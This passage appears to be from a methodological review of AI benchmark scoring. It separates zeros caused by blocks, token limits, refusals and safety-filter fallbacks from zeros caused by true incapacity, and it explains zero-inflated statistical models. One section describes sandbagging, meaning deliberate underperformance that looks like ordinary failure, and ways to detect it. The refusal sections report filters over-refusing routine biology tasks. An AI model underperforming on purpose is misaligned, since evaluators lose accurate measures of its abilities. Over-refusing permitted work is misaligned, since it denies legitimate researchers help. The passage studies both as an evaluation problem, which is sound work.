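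Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, built a benchmark in which tool use is the ability under test. In 750 of its 1,000 tasks, the model must consult a tool that returns a value it would be unlikely to guess. Soni sorts the failures on these tasks into three classes:

- Tool-Skip: the run contains no valid executed call.
- Result-Ignore: the model calls the tool but does not use the result.
- Output-Fabrication: the model calls the tool but adds invented data to the answer.

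The other 250 tasks need no tool, and Soni labels any call there Unnecessary-Tool-Use.

Across 19 models, Tool-Skip occurred in 12% to 29% of tasks that required a tool, and it was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Skipping the tool makes a correct answer very unlikely, so these zeros look like blocked attempts in a score file. The label also combines two causes, because a model may have answered from memory without attempting a call, or attempted one in a form that the harness could not execute.

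Soni ran 22 models and excluded three from the main ranking. A software fault had turned one model's output into invalid raw tokens, which is a clear case of blocking. The other two wrote answers styled as tool calls, but the harness recorded no clean executed calls. These two are harder to classify because a more tolerant parser might have accepted their answers.

Llama-3.1-8B scored 0% on the tasks that needed no tool, while 17 of the other 18 models scored above 95%. Llama called a tool on 98% of these tasks, which counts as a failure under Soni's rules whatever the answer. The 0% is good evidence of poor judgement about when to use tools, but it doesn't measure the model's knowledge.

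### Tasks that no model can solve

A broken task persistently blocks every model. Benchmark builders find many such tasks before release. Li and colleagues found that many open-source tool servers had bugs or lacked a function their tasks required, so they repaired them or wrote new ones. Each round of checking took about five hours per task. Liang and colleagues used one AI agent to write tasks and another to check them, and the tasks needed an average of 2.67 rounds of repair before they passed.

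The most direct check for a broken task is to solve it. Wang and colleagues ran a reference sequence of actions for each generated task and discarded the task if the sequence failed. A successful run proves that a solution exists and that the checker accepts it.

A sound task can still break during testing. Liang and colleagues scored only runs in which the harness had rebuilt the starting state correctly and the evaluation had finished. Excluding the other runs is safe if the faults are unrelated to the model. An agent that crashed the evaluation by corrupting the calendar would violate that assumption.

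A missing tool does not prove that a task is unsolvable. One of Li and colleagues' tasks asked the agent to add licence information to dataset pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The Hugging Face tools could not edit pages, but the prompt pointed to a file with an access token, which the agent could have used from the command line. DeepSeek-V3.1 identified the right licence but never used the token this way. An evaluator who noticed only that the tools could not edit pages might wrongly record the task as blocked.

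### Unfinished answers as censored data

When a response reaches the token limit, the harness usually records a 0, but nobody knows how the response would have ended. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that these patients survived at least until the end of the trial, and call such survival times *right-censored*.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) applies this idea to language models. Its statistical model, CRATER, measures time in output tokens. Each response has a natural length *T*, at which it would end if nothing stopped it, and a limit *C*. It can end correctly or incorrectly before the limit, or reach the limit unfinished.

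Three responses by Qwen3-8B to a problem from the MATH dataset illustrate these outcomes. The problem asks for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. One response reached the correct answer after 1,478 tokens. Another miscalculated the remainder of 6,241 divided by 97 as 13 instead of 33 while testing 97, and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third tested small primes one at a time and was still testing 43 when it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

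This last response had some chance of success, so it was not a structural zero. Testing primes in order eventually leads to 97, and the same model solved the problem on another run with tokens left over.

CRATER describes the process with two rates, which statisticians call hazards. Among responses still unfinished at length *t*, *h*₁(*t*) is the rate at which they end correctly and *h*₂(*t*) is the rate at which they end incorrectly. The probability that a response is still unfinished at length *t* is

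*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [*h*₁(*u*) + *h*₂(*u*)] d*u*).

The probability that it has ended with outcome *k* by then, where *k* is 1 for correct and 2 for incorrect, is

*F*ₖ(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *S*(*u*) *h*ₖ(*u*) d*u*.

At every length, *F*₁, *F*₂ and *S* add up to 1. Suppose the rates are constant at 0.3 correct and 0.1 incorrect endings per thousand tokens. At a limit of 4,000 tokens, about 60% of responses have ended correctly, 20% incorrectly, and 20% are unfinished.

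Jiang and colleagues estimate the rates by maximising the likelihood, which measures how well the model accounts for the observed data. They let the rates vary with the question's text, the language model and the length so far, and add a penalty that discourages abrupt changes in how the rates vary with length. Each response multiplies the likelihood by one term:

| Observation | Term in the likelihood |
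|---|---|
| Correct ending at length *t* | *h*₁(*t*) *S*(*t*) |
| Incorrect ending at length *t* | *h*₂(*t*) *S*(*t*) |
| Unfinished at the limit *C* | *S*(*C*) |

The statistical model's term for an unfinished response depends only on the response having reached the token limit, not on whether the answer would have been right. Recording a 0 treats the answer as a failure, and labelling that 0 structural also treats success as impossible.

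Jiang and colleagues collected ten responses per question from each of ten models, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The models' zeros on the 1,387 questions they set aside for evaluation had very different causes.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Unfinished | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.2% | 12.8% | 2.0% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% |
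| Gemma4-31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% |

More than four fifths of Qwen3.5-9B's zeros were unfinished responses, while nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's were wrong answers. Qwen3.5-9B is nine points behind Gemma4-31B on zero-filled accuracy, which counts unfinished responses as wrong, but level with it on valid-only accuracy, which excludes them. Without a token limit, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on these responses could be from 88.2%, if all the unfinished ones would have been wrong, to 97.9%, if all would have been right.

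For every model, the fitted rate of correct endings rises early and then falls, so a response that has already run long is less likely to reach a correct ending soon. For Qwen3-8B, the rate of incorrect endings eventually exceeds the rate of correct ones, so a response that ends at that stage is more likely to be wrong than right. For Qwen3.5-9B, incorrect endings stay relatively rare, which suggests that many of its unfinished responses would have ended correctly if allowed to continue.

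CRATER covers only lengths up to the token limit. An evaluator can't infer from these data what would have happened after 4,096 tokens without further assumptions, and finding out requires raising the limit, as Fan did for Claude Haiku 4.5's long JSON answers.

Harder questions tend to need longer answers, so truncation is related to ability, and this limits how much retries help. Using a limit of 512 tokens, Jiang and colleagues first predicted the chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts by treating the attempts at each question as independent. The average prediction was 90.1%, but the observed figure was 51.4%. Part of the gap probably arises because some questions need a long answer every time, so retrying under the same limit rarely helps. When they corrected the predicted success rates and allowed for further differences between questions, the prediction fell to 52.1%.

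A token limit does produce a true structural zero when even the shortest acceptable answer is too long to fit.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which set off a dispute about overlong answers and unsolvable tasks. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles whose size they could increase. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to list every move to transfer a stack of disks from one peg to another. In River Crossing, it had to ferry pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent was there. Accuracy fell to zero on every puzzle beyond a certain size, and the researchers interpreted this as a limit on the models' reasoning.

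Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's Claude Opus listed as co-author. It attributed many of the zeros to the test. Lawsen later said he had written it as a joke and that it contained errors, but two of its objections deserve separate treatment.

A Tower of Hanoi with *N* disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. At roughly ten tokens per move (an assumed figure), 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is more than the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues at Apple allowed. Under this assumption, the models couldn't list every move for 13 or more disks, so those zeros don't measure reasoning ability. But accuracy had already collapsed by about ten disks, where the list needs only about 10,000 tokens, so the output limit alone can't explain those failures. Shojaee and colleagues also reported that the models wrote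 less reasoning as the puzzles approached the point of collapse, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

The reply also reported that models did well when asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. This avoids the length problem, but it tests whether a model knows the algorithm and leaves the long, error-prone execution to a computer.

The objection about River Crossing is correct for the larger puzzles, which have no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles and scored the models' answers as failures. These scores are structural zeros in the strictest sense, since no level of ability could have changed them. But the objection does not apply to the smaller puzzles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

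Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, published in July 2025. The models they tested easily solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at around eight disks, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages. Eight disks take 255 moves, well within the output limit.

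## Refusals and deliberate underperformance

A model can also score zero because it declines the task or a safety filter stops it from answering. Both kinds of refusal block the attempt, as a parsing error does, but they depend on the content of the task rather than the format of the answer. Refusals are therefore most common in subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, where evaluators most want to know what a model can do.

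### What counts as a refusal

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) separates refusals by source. In a *model refusal*, the model itself declines, sometimes after working on the task for a while. In an *API refusal*, the provider's safety filter blocks the request or the answer. (The API is the channel through which outside software uses the model.) API refusals are easy to count because they usually leave a code or a fixed message in the log, but model refusals are ordinary text that someone has to interpret.

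Evaluators differ on what counts as a refusal. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of finding and exploiting security flaws, counts a refusal only when the model clearly does not attempt the task. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also counts partial refusals, in which the model replaces the requested information with general background or a safer alternative. When a rubric grades only content, a partial refusal looks like a weak answer, and the evaluator may attribute it to a lack of ability.

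Evaluators can also mistake incapacity for refusal. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026) warns that a keyword, a failed command, a missing submission or an inability to do the task is not enough to show that a model refused. The word "can't", for example, appears in the refusal "I can't help with that" but also in "I can't find the password", which may be an honest report of failure.

### Refused tasks are not a random sample

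Wintermute and colleagues ran 16 combinations of model and harness on 61 routine biology tasks from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the providers' filters. For example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused only 4%.

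Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react mainly to surface wording. One routine task asks for peptides that bind a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers might, and the word "toxin" could trigger a filter. Repeated attempts at such a task may all fail, even though the same legitimate analysis goes through when worded differently. Some refusals vary from run to run, so they fit neither a purely persistent block nor a purely per-attempt one.

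*RefusalBench* (2026) groups its biology prompts in threes to separate the effect of risk from the effect of wording. The prompts in each group frame the task the same way and differ only in the biological target and its regulatory risk.

LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Claude Fable 5.1 in 10,552 runs in September 2026. The model refused almost every task about pathogens but none about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. On one benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio found it hard to compare the model's scores with those of Claude Opus 5 because the two had attempted different numbers of tasks, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

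Refusal rates also varied by harness. On another benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi harness and 16.8% in Claude Code. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after it had run four commands. An evaluator who checks only the first reply would miss these refusals.

Refusals can also distort error rates. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave models 100 stand-ins for toxin sequences and 100 harmless sequences to screen. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences, so its detection rate is based on the remaining 29 toxin stand-ins, and it is unknown whether the model would have recognised the 71 it refused.

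### How evaluators score refusals

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, count refusals as failures. They ran each model three times on 39 Cybench hacking challenges. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before making any tool calls and scored 0%. They call this a "policy-filter outcome" rather than evidence that the model lacks the ability. The same model earned 88.4% of the points on a test of defensive investigation.

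They also tested three GPT-5.6 models before and after their account passed an OpenAI verification check. The valid-only column below follows from their counts.

| Model | Refused | Zero-filled accuracy | Valid-only accuracy | Zero-filled, after verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 of 117 | 9.4% | 100% (11 of 11) | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 of 117 | 65.8% | 98.7% (77 of 78) | 85.5% |
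| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 of 117 | 79.5% | 86.9% (93 of 107) | 72.6% |

Sol's zero-filled accuracy was clearly far below its ability, but valid-only accuracy probably overstates ability. Sol's 11 successes out of 11 could be luck. Terra's 77 out of 78 are harder to attribute to luck, and the filter may have stopped the more difficult challenges more often.

The definition of a refusal also inflates valid-only accuracy. Kassianik and colleagues looked for refusals only among failed attempts, and their text detector matched statements of inability as well as statements of policy. If a model gave up and said it could not find the answer, the detector could have counted a real failure as a refusal.

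The scores after verification are also an imperfect measure of ability. Luna's score fell, and all three models did worse on the defensive test, so something besides the account's status probably changed. Kassianik and colleagues treat the comparison as observational for this reason.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) also keeps refusals in the denominator. It splits each of 430 tasks into explaining a security flaw, demonstrating it and writing a working exploit. Explanations counted as safe requests and exploits as risky ones, while experts rated each demonstration by how much it would help an attacker. Five of seven closed models refused every risky request and 28% to 62% of the safe ones. Three open-weight models rarely refused and had the highest success rates, 62–68% on safe requests and 59–64% on risky ones. These success rates combine willingness with skill, and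 they can't be used to estimate p on risky requests for the five models that refused them all.

*PentestEval* reran refused attempts instead of counting them as failures of ability. It found only 6 refusals in 648 runs of its two exploit-writing stages, so rerunning them hardly affected the scores. Rerunning would not have helped Fable 5 on Cybench, where it refused every challenge three times.

Averaging scores across models can hide refusals. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), two of the four models tested on a long-form virology benchmark refused most or all of the prompts, which lowered the average model score. This was one of only two benchmarks on which novices with AI assistance beat the average model. Because the refusals lowered that average, the result could overstate how much people add to what the models can do. The human and model versions of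 the task also differed slightly.

### When a weaker model answers

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry content, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its outputs. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions, but benchmarks can contain more of these subjects than ordinary use does. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing company, found that Opus answered in about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and it included those answers in Fable's score.

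What an evaluator sees depends on how they access the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, Anthropic's apps switched models automatically, while the API returned a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on the fallback. Claude Code logged the switch as a separate event, so evaluators could not tell from the answer text which model had written it. Constellation Research reported that a conversation in the apps stays on Opus after a switch. One flagged message can therefore lead to Opus answering all the later ones.

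If a fraction *r* of the tasks goes to the fallback model,

recorded score = (1 − *r*) × *p*₁ + *r* × *p*₂,

where *p*₁ is the main model's success rate on the tasks it keeps and *p*₂ is the fallback's success rate on the tasks it receives. Neither is the main model's ability on the whole test.

On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the testing company Vals AI recorded 93.18% with the fallback to Opus and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The 37.6-point difference is the share of questions that Opus answered correctly, which is two fifths of all the correct answers. Opus must have answered at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most 44.4%, because Fable got 55.56% right by itself. Fable was therefore right on 89% to 100% of the questions it answered.

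Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also lists how many tasks a fallback model helped with, so readers can calculate the score on the remaining tasks.

| Test | Tasks with fallback | Score with fallback | Fallback counted as failure | Score on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.90% | 10.69% | 41.8% (28 of 67) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 86.5% (211 of 244) |

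On SRE Bench, the success rate was 16.4% on tasks with a fallback and 41.8% on the rest. The fallback models may be weaker, or the classifiers may have flagged harder tasks. Running a fallback model on all 262 tasks would help separate these explanations by showing whether that model also does better on the 67 unflagged tasks.

Some results combine work from both models. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, runs sometimes switched from Fable 5 to Opus partway through, so no calculation can separate the two models' contributions. On ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, the classifiers diverted every task, so a fallback score measures only Opus.

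The same model name can also score differently on different dates. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after launch and later restored it with a new cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic says flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Mercor, a company that runs its own benchmarks, then measured 54.8% on its software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor links the drop to coding requests going to Opus instead.

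Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with a covert limit on its usefulness for AI research, which Anthropic reversed after a backlash from researchers and developers. Anthropic's revised system card describes a visible fallback to an Opus model instead. A visible fallback leaves a record, but a covert limit can lower a score without producing a refusal, and an evaluator would probably mistake the result for a lack of ability.

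### Testing a model without its safeguards

Evaluators can avoid many refusals by testing a version of the model without some of its safeguards, usually with the developer's cooperation. The British and American government testing bodies did this for the American closed models in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026). They switched off the models' system-level safeguards, which public users cannot do, to measure their maximum ability.

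How much such a test shows about the released model depends on what the developer removed. Turning off an external filter leaves the model unchanged. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5, which it offers to selected organisations, as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. A Mythos 5 score is therefore good evidence of what Fable 5 could do if its filters failed. Anthropic concedes that it probably can't prevent every way of bypassing them.

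A version without refusal training has different weights from the released model, and refusal training may also have raised or lowered other abilities, so the version's score is only an estimate of the released model's p. If the version succeeds at a task, the released model may well have the same ability. If it fails, the evaluator can rule out a trained refusal as the cause. Neither result shows how often the released model refuses or what its users can get from it.

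In the assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not achieve the most severe kind of exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, so its 0 out of 41 is evidence of low ability, unlike Fable 5's 0 out of 117, which came from refusals.

### Removed knowledge

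Moonshot limited the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyberattack material from its training. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports results from the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released model and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3.

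The cuts lowered p and left π unchanged. The released model can still attempt the tasks but is less likely to succeed. A version without refusal training would not regain the lost 9.5 points, because the model never learned the missing material. An evaluator who compared the two scores and assumed blocking caused the difference would estimate π at about 0.1, even though nothing blocked the released model.

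### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also answer wrongly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. If the wrong answer is plausible, nothing in the log shows that it was deliberate, and it looks like a sampling zero.

Suppose a hypothetical model could solve each task 80% of the time but deliberately spoils half of its attempts at random. Its results follow the same pattern as those of an honest model that succeeds 40% of the time, so a zero-inflated model finds no excess zeros. If the model instead fails the same tasks every time, the zeros look like the result of a persistent block or true incapacity, and the zero-inflated model might label them structural.

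Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can also detect some cases. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model from the pattern of answers, so a model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones looks improbable. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) told models to behave with maximum caution on a test of responses to harmful requests. When the instruction affected only some questions, the method caught at least 80% of the altered runs, using a threshold that would also flag 10% of ordinary models. When the instruction affected every question, detection required an earlier estimate of the model's ability.

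These instructions changed how cautiously the models behaved, not how many problems they could solve, so the detection rate on a capability test could be quite different.

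## How zero-inflated models work

A zero-inflated model treats a data set as a mixture of two groups. One group can produce only zeros, while the other follows an ordinary probability distribution, which also produces some zeros. The model estimates the size of the first group from the zeros that the ordinary distribution cannot account for.

### From soldering defects to repeated attempts

The best-known zero-inflated model comes from Lambert (1992), *Zero-Inflated Poisson Regression, With an Application to Defects in Manufacturing*, which analysed an experiment at AT&T Bell Laboratories on soldering components to circuit boards. The engineers divided 25 boards into 675 areas and counted the bad joints in each. They found none in 81% of the areas. The Poisson is the usual distribution for counts of rare events, but even the most complex Poisson model predicted zeros in only 71%. It also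 predicted nine or more defects in too few areas (3.7%, against an actual 5.2%). Changing the predicted defect rate could not fix both errors, because lowering it would have produced more zeros but even fewer large counts.

Lambert proposed that the process moved between a perfect state, in which defects were almost impossible, and an imperfect state, in which their number followed a Poisson distribution with mean λ. If π is the probability of the perfect state, an area has no defects with probability π + (1 − π)e^(−λ).

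Two combinations of board surface and solder averaged about the same number of defects, but one was in the perfect state more often, while the other had fewer defects when in the imperfect state. AI evaluators face the same problem when two systems get equal scores, one because of blocked attempts and the other because of weaker ability.

Lambert also had outside evidence for the split. The engineers had run the experiment before at another factory, where few areas were free of defects and a plain Poisson model fitted well. The effects Lambert estimated for the imperfect state agreed with those earlier results.

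A Poisson count has no upper limit, but an AI system can't succeed more than *n* times in *n* attempts. Hall (2000), in *Zero-inflated Poisson and binomial regression with random effects*, adapted Lambert's method to counts with an upper bound. The resulting model is called the *zero-inflated binomial*. Wang (2004), in *Parameter Estimation for Mixtures of Generalized Linear Mixed-effects Models*, classifies this model as a two-component mixture in which one component is always zero.

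### The zero-inflated binomial

To use this model, an evaluator runs *n* attempts at each task in one delivery format and counts the successes, *k*. With probability π, a persistent block affects the task and *k* is 0. Otherwise, each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. This gives

P(0) = π + (1 − π)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

and, for *k* from 1 to *n*,

P(*k*) = (1 − π) × C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

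where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* attempts succeed. The first equation adds up two ways to get no successes. Either something blocked the task, or nothing did and every attempt failed anyway.

In its simplest form, the model gives every unblocked task the same *p*. A block must also apply to every attempt at a task. If attempts are blocked independently, each succeeds with probability (1 − π)*p*, and the counts follow an ordinary binomial distribution with no excess zeros.

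### A hundred tasks, each tried twice

In an invented example, an AI system tries each of 100 tasks twice. It fails both attempts on 58 tasks, succeeds once on 24 and succeeds twice on 18. That is 60 successes in 200 attempts, a raw success rate of 30%.

| Successes in two attempts | Observed tasks | Plain binomial, *p* = 0.3 | Zero-inflated, *p* = 0.6, π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 49 | 58 |
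| 1 | 24 | 42 | 24 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 18 |

If every attempt had a 30% chance of success, about 9 tasks would have two successes, but the observed number is twice that. When the system succeeds at a task once, it tends to succeed again, which suggests that its success rate on some tasks is well above 30%.

The tasks with at least one success are enough to estimate *p*, because under the model none of them was blocked. Dividing P(2) by P(1) cancels the factor 1 − π:

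P(2) / P(1) = *p*² / [2*p*(1 − *p*)] = *p* / [2(1 − *p*)].

The observed ratio is 18/24, or 0.75. Setting *p* / [2(1 − *p*)] equal to 0.75 gives *p* = 1.5(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.6.

With *p* = 0.6, an unblocked task has a probability of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 of at least one success in two attempts. There were 42 tasks with a success, so about 42/0.84 = 50 tasks were unblocked. The other 50 were blocked, so π = 0.5. Of the 50 unblocked tasks, 16%, or 8, should fail twice by chance. Adding these to the 50 blocked tasks gives the 58 tasks observed with no successes.

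The probability that an all-zero task belongs to the structural class is therefore

π / [π + (1 − π)(1 − *p*)²] = 0.5 / 0.58 ≈ 0.86.

This 86% applies equally to all 58 tasks. The counts don't show which 8 were unlucky. Of the system's 140 failed attempts, the model treats 100 as structural zeros and 40 as sampling zeros.

The raw 30% is the zero-filled accuracy. The 60% estimates the valid-only accuracy without a list of the blocked tasks. This estimate is less precise than one might expect from 200 attempts, because it depends on how the 42 tasks with at least one success divide into 24 with one success and 18 with two. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.45 to 0.75 for *p* and 0.37 to 0.63 for π.

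More attempts per task would make it less likely that a task scores all zeros through bad luck. With ten attempts and a *p* of 0.6, an unblocked task would fail every time with a probability of about 0.0001. Nearly every all-zero task would then be structural, though the cause could still be true incapacity rather than the format.

### Estimation by expectation-maximisation

The hand calculation works because the example has only two attempts per task and no other variables. For larger problems, analysts usually look for the values of π and *p* that maximise the likelihood. If they knew which zeros were structural, they could calculate π directly as the share of blocked tasks and *p* as the success rate on the rest.

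The *expectation-maximisation* algorithm, or EM, fills in this missing information with probabilities and then improves them. It starts from rough guesses and alternates between two steps:

1. In the expectation step, it uses the current π and *p* to calculate the probability that each all-zero task is structural.
2. In the maximisation step, it treats these probabilities as fractions of tasks. The new π is the expected number of structural tasks divided by all tasks. The new *p* is the number of successes divided by the expected number of attempts on unblocked tasks.

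*Bayesian and frequentist approaches on estimation and testing for a zero-inflated binomial* (Nam, Kim and Ng) suggests starting π at the share of all-zero tasks and *p* at the raw success rate, which are 0.58 and 0.30 in the example. The first expectation step gives each all-zero task a probability of 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.42 × 0.49) = 0.738 of being structural. The 58 all-zero tasks then count as 42.8 structural tasks out of 100, so π becomes 0.428. The remaining 57.2 unblocked tasks have 114.4 attempts and 60 successes, so *p* becomes 0.525.

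| Round | Probability that an all-zero task is structural | π | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.738 | 0.428 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.768 | 0.445 | 0.541 |
| 5 | 0.825 | 0.479 | 0.576 |
| 10 | 0.856 | 0.496 | 0.596 |
| Limit | 0.862 | 0.500 | 0.600 |

The likelihood never falls from one round to the next. Lambert notes that Newton-Raphson, another standard method, is usually faster when it works, but it failed on the final model of the soldering data.

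Nam and colleagues also describe a test for excess zeros that compares the maximum likelihoods of the zero-inflated and plain binomial models. The test halves the usual p-value because π can't be negative. For the hundred tasks, the p-value is about 0.00001. This is strong evidence against a single success rate for all tasks, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could give the same result without any blocking. In Nam and colleagues' simulations, estimates and tests were less reliable when the success probability was close to zero, the range that matters most for dangerous capabilities.

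### Bayesian fitting

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of π and *p* before seeing the data. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood to get the *posterior*, which shows how plausible each combination of values is given the data. This provides a distribution for π and for *p* instead of a single best value for each.

For the simple model, Nam and colleagues build an exact formula for the posterior by considering every possible number of structural tasks. In the example, this number can range from 0 to 58. If it is 0, the system had 60 successes and 140 failures on unblocked tasks, and *p* is near 0.3. If it is 50, the system had 60 successes and 40 failures, and *p* is near 0.6. The posterior averages over all 59 cases, giving more weight to those that fit the data better.

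More complicated models rarely have such a formula, so analysts sample from the posterior by computer. A common approach gives every zero a hidden indicator, equal to 1 if the zero is structural and 0 otherwise. The program draws values for the indicators given the current parameters, then draws new parameters given the indicators, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which a task's indicator is 1 estimates the probability that the task was blocked.

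*A Zero-Inflated Poisson Latent Position Cluster Model* (Lu, Rastelli and Friel, 2025) uses hidden indicators to analyze social networks. One of its data sets counts how often pairs of criminal suspects attended the same summits. A zero may mean that two suspects never met, or that they met without the police knowing. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret a structural zero as a missing count, and their program also draws a plausible value for it.

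This interpretation suits AI evaluation better than Lambert's because a blocked attempt may involve a real ability that the harness failed to record, as when the grader rejected the correct product for its commas. A soldering process in its perfect state has no defects to record. An evaluator could use the same method to estimate how a blocked attempt would have scored, but the estimate would depend entirely on the model's assumptions about *p*.

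A prior can also include outside knowledge. If earlier logs showed that a harness blocks between 2% and 5% of tasks, the evaluator could concentrate the prior for π in that range. An excess of zeros much larger than 5% would then count mostly as evidence of difficult tasks.

### Predictors for blocking and for success

Real tests combine many formats, systems and tasks, so π and *p* vary. As in Lambert's soldering model, each can have its own equation. For AI scores, both would usually be logistic equations, which turn any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

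log[π / (1 − π)] = γ₀ + γ₁ × (strict schema) + γ₂ × (number of tool calls)

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = ability − difficulty

The first equation predicts blocking from features of the format, and the second predicts success from the AI system's ability and the task's difficulty. Suppose γ₀ is −3, γ₁ is 2, γ₂ is 0, and ability exceeds difficulty by 1. The blocking rate is then about 5% in plain text and 27% in a strict schema, while *p* is 0.73 in both. The expected score falls from 0.70 to 0.53 with no change in ability.

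Most benchmarks record one attempt per task. The equations can still be fitted to these single zeros and ones. *Binary Classification with Imbalanced Data* does this for infection status with a *zero-inflated Bernoulli* model. Because there are no repeated attempts to compare, the split between the two kinds of zero depends on how scores change with the predictors.

Tomo, Eguchi and Yoneoka (2026) show in *Zero-Inflated Logistic Regression Models with Shared Design* that if a variable makes both success and structural zeros more likely, an ordinary logistic regression, which ignores structural zeros, can give its effect the wrong sign. In a hypothetical AI example, a setting that makes a system reason for longer raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.8, but more responses hit the token limit, so π rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The average score falls from 0.45 to 0.40, and an ordinary regression would suggest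 that longer reasoning makes the system worse at the tasks.

In their simulations, two of the variables had true effects of 1.0 and 0.5 on success, and both also made structural zeros more likely.

| Share of structural zeros | True effect | Ordinary regression, average estimate | Zero-inflated regression, average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
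| 33% | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 33% | 0.5 | −0.17 | −0.01 |

The zero-inflated regression removed almost all of the bias with 10% structural zeros, but its estimates were still far from the true values with 33%. The model's two equations contained the same variables, so swapping them would not change the fit, and the rule for telling them apart relied on the biased ordinary regression.

An evaluator can avoid this exchange by putting some variables in only one equation, but those exclusions must match how the test works. The division above, with format features in one equation and difficulty in the other, conflicts with much of the evidence on AI systems. Asking for JSON can make a system reason worse, so format belongs in the success equation too. Hard problems need longer answers, which hit token limits more often, so difficulty also belongs in the blocking equation.

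### Adding a block to item response theory

The success equation above is a simple case of item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the *Rasch model*, the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. Ability and difficulty are therefore on the same scale, and a system whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success.

In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) use a version with two parameters per task. The log-odds of success are *aθ* + *b*, where *θ* is the language model's ability, *b* is the task's easiness, and *a* is the task's discrimination, or how sharply success depends on ability. They fitted it to results from 140 language models on MATH-500 and 2,211 on six tests from a public leaderboard.

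Their model has no separate process for zeros. If a parser rejects a correct answer, the fit has to attribute the failure to low ability, a hard task or chance. A zero-inflated version multiplies the success probability by the chance of escaping a block:

P(success) = (1 − π) × 1 / [1 + e^(−(*aθ* + *b*))].

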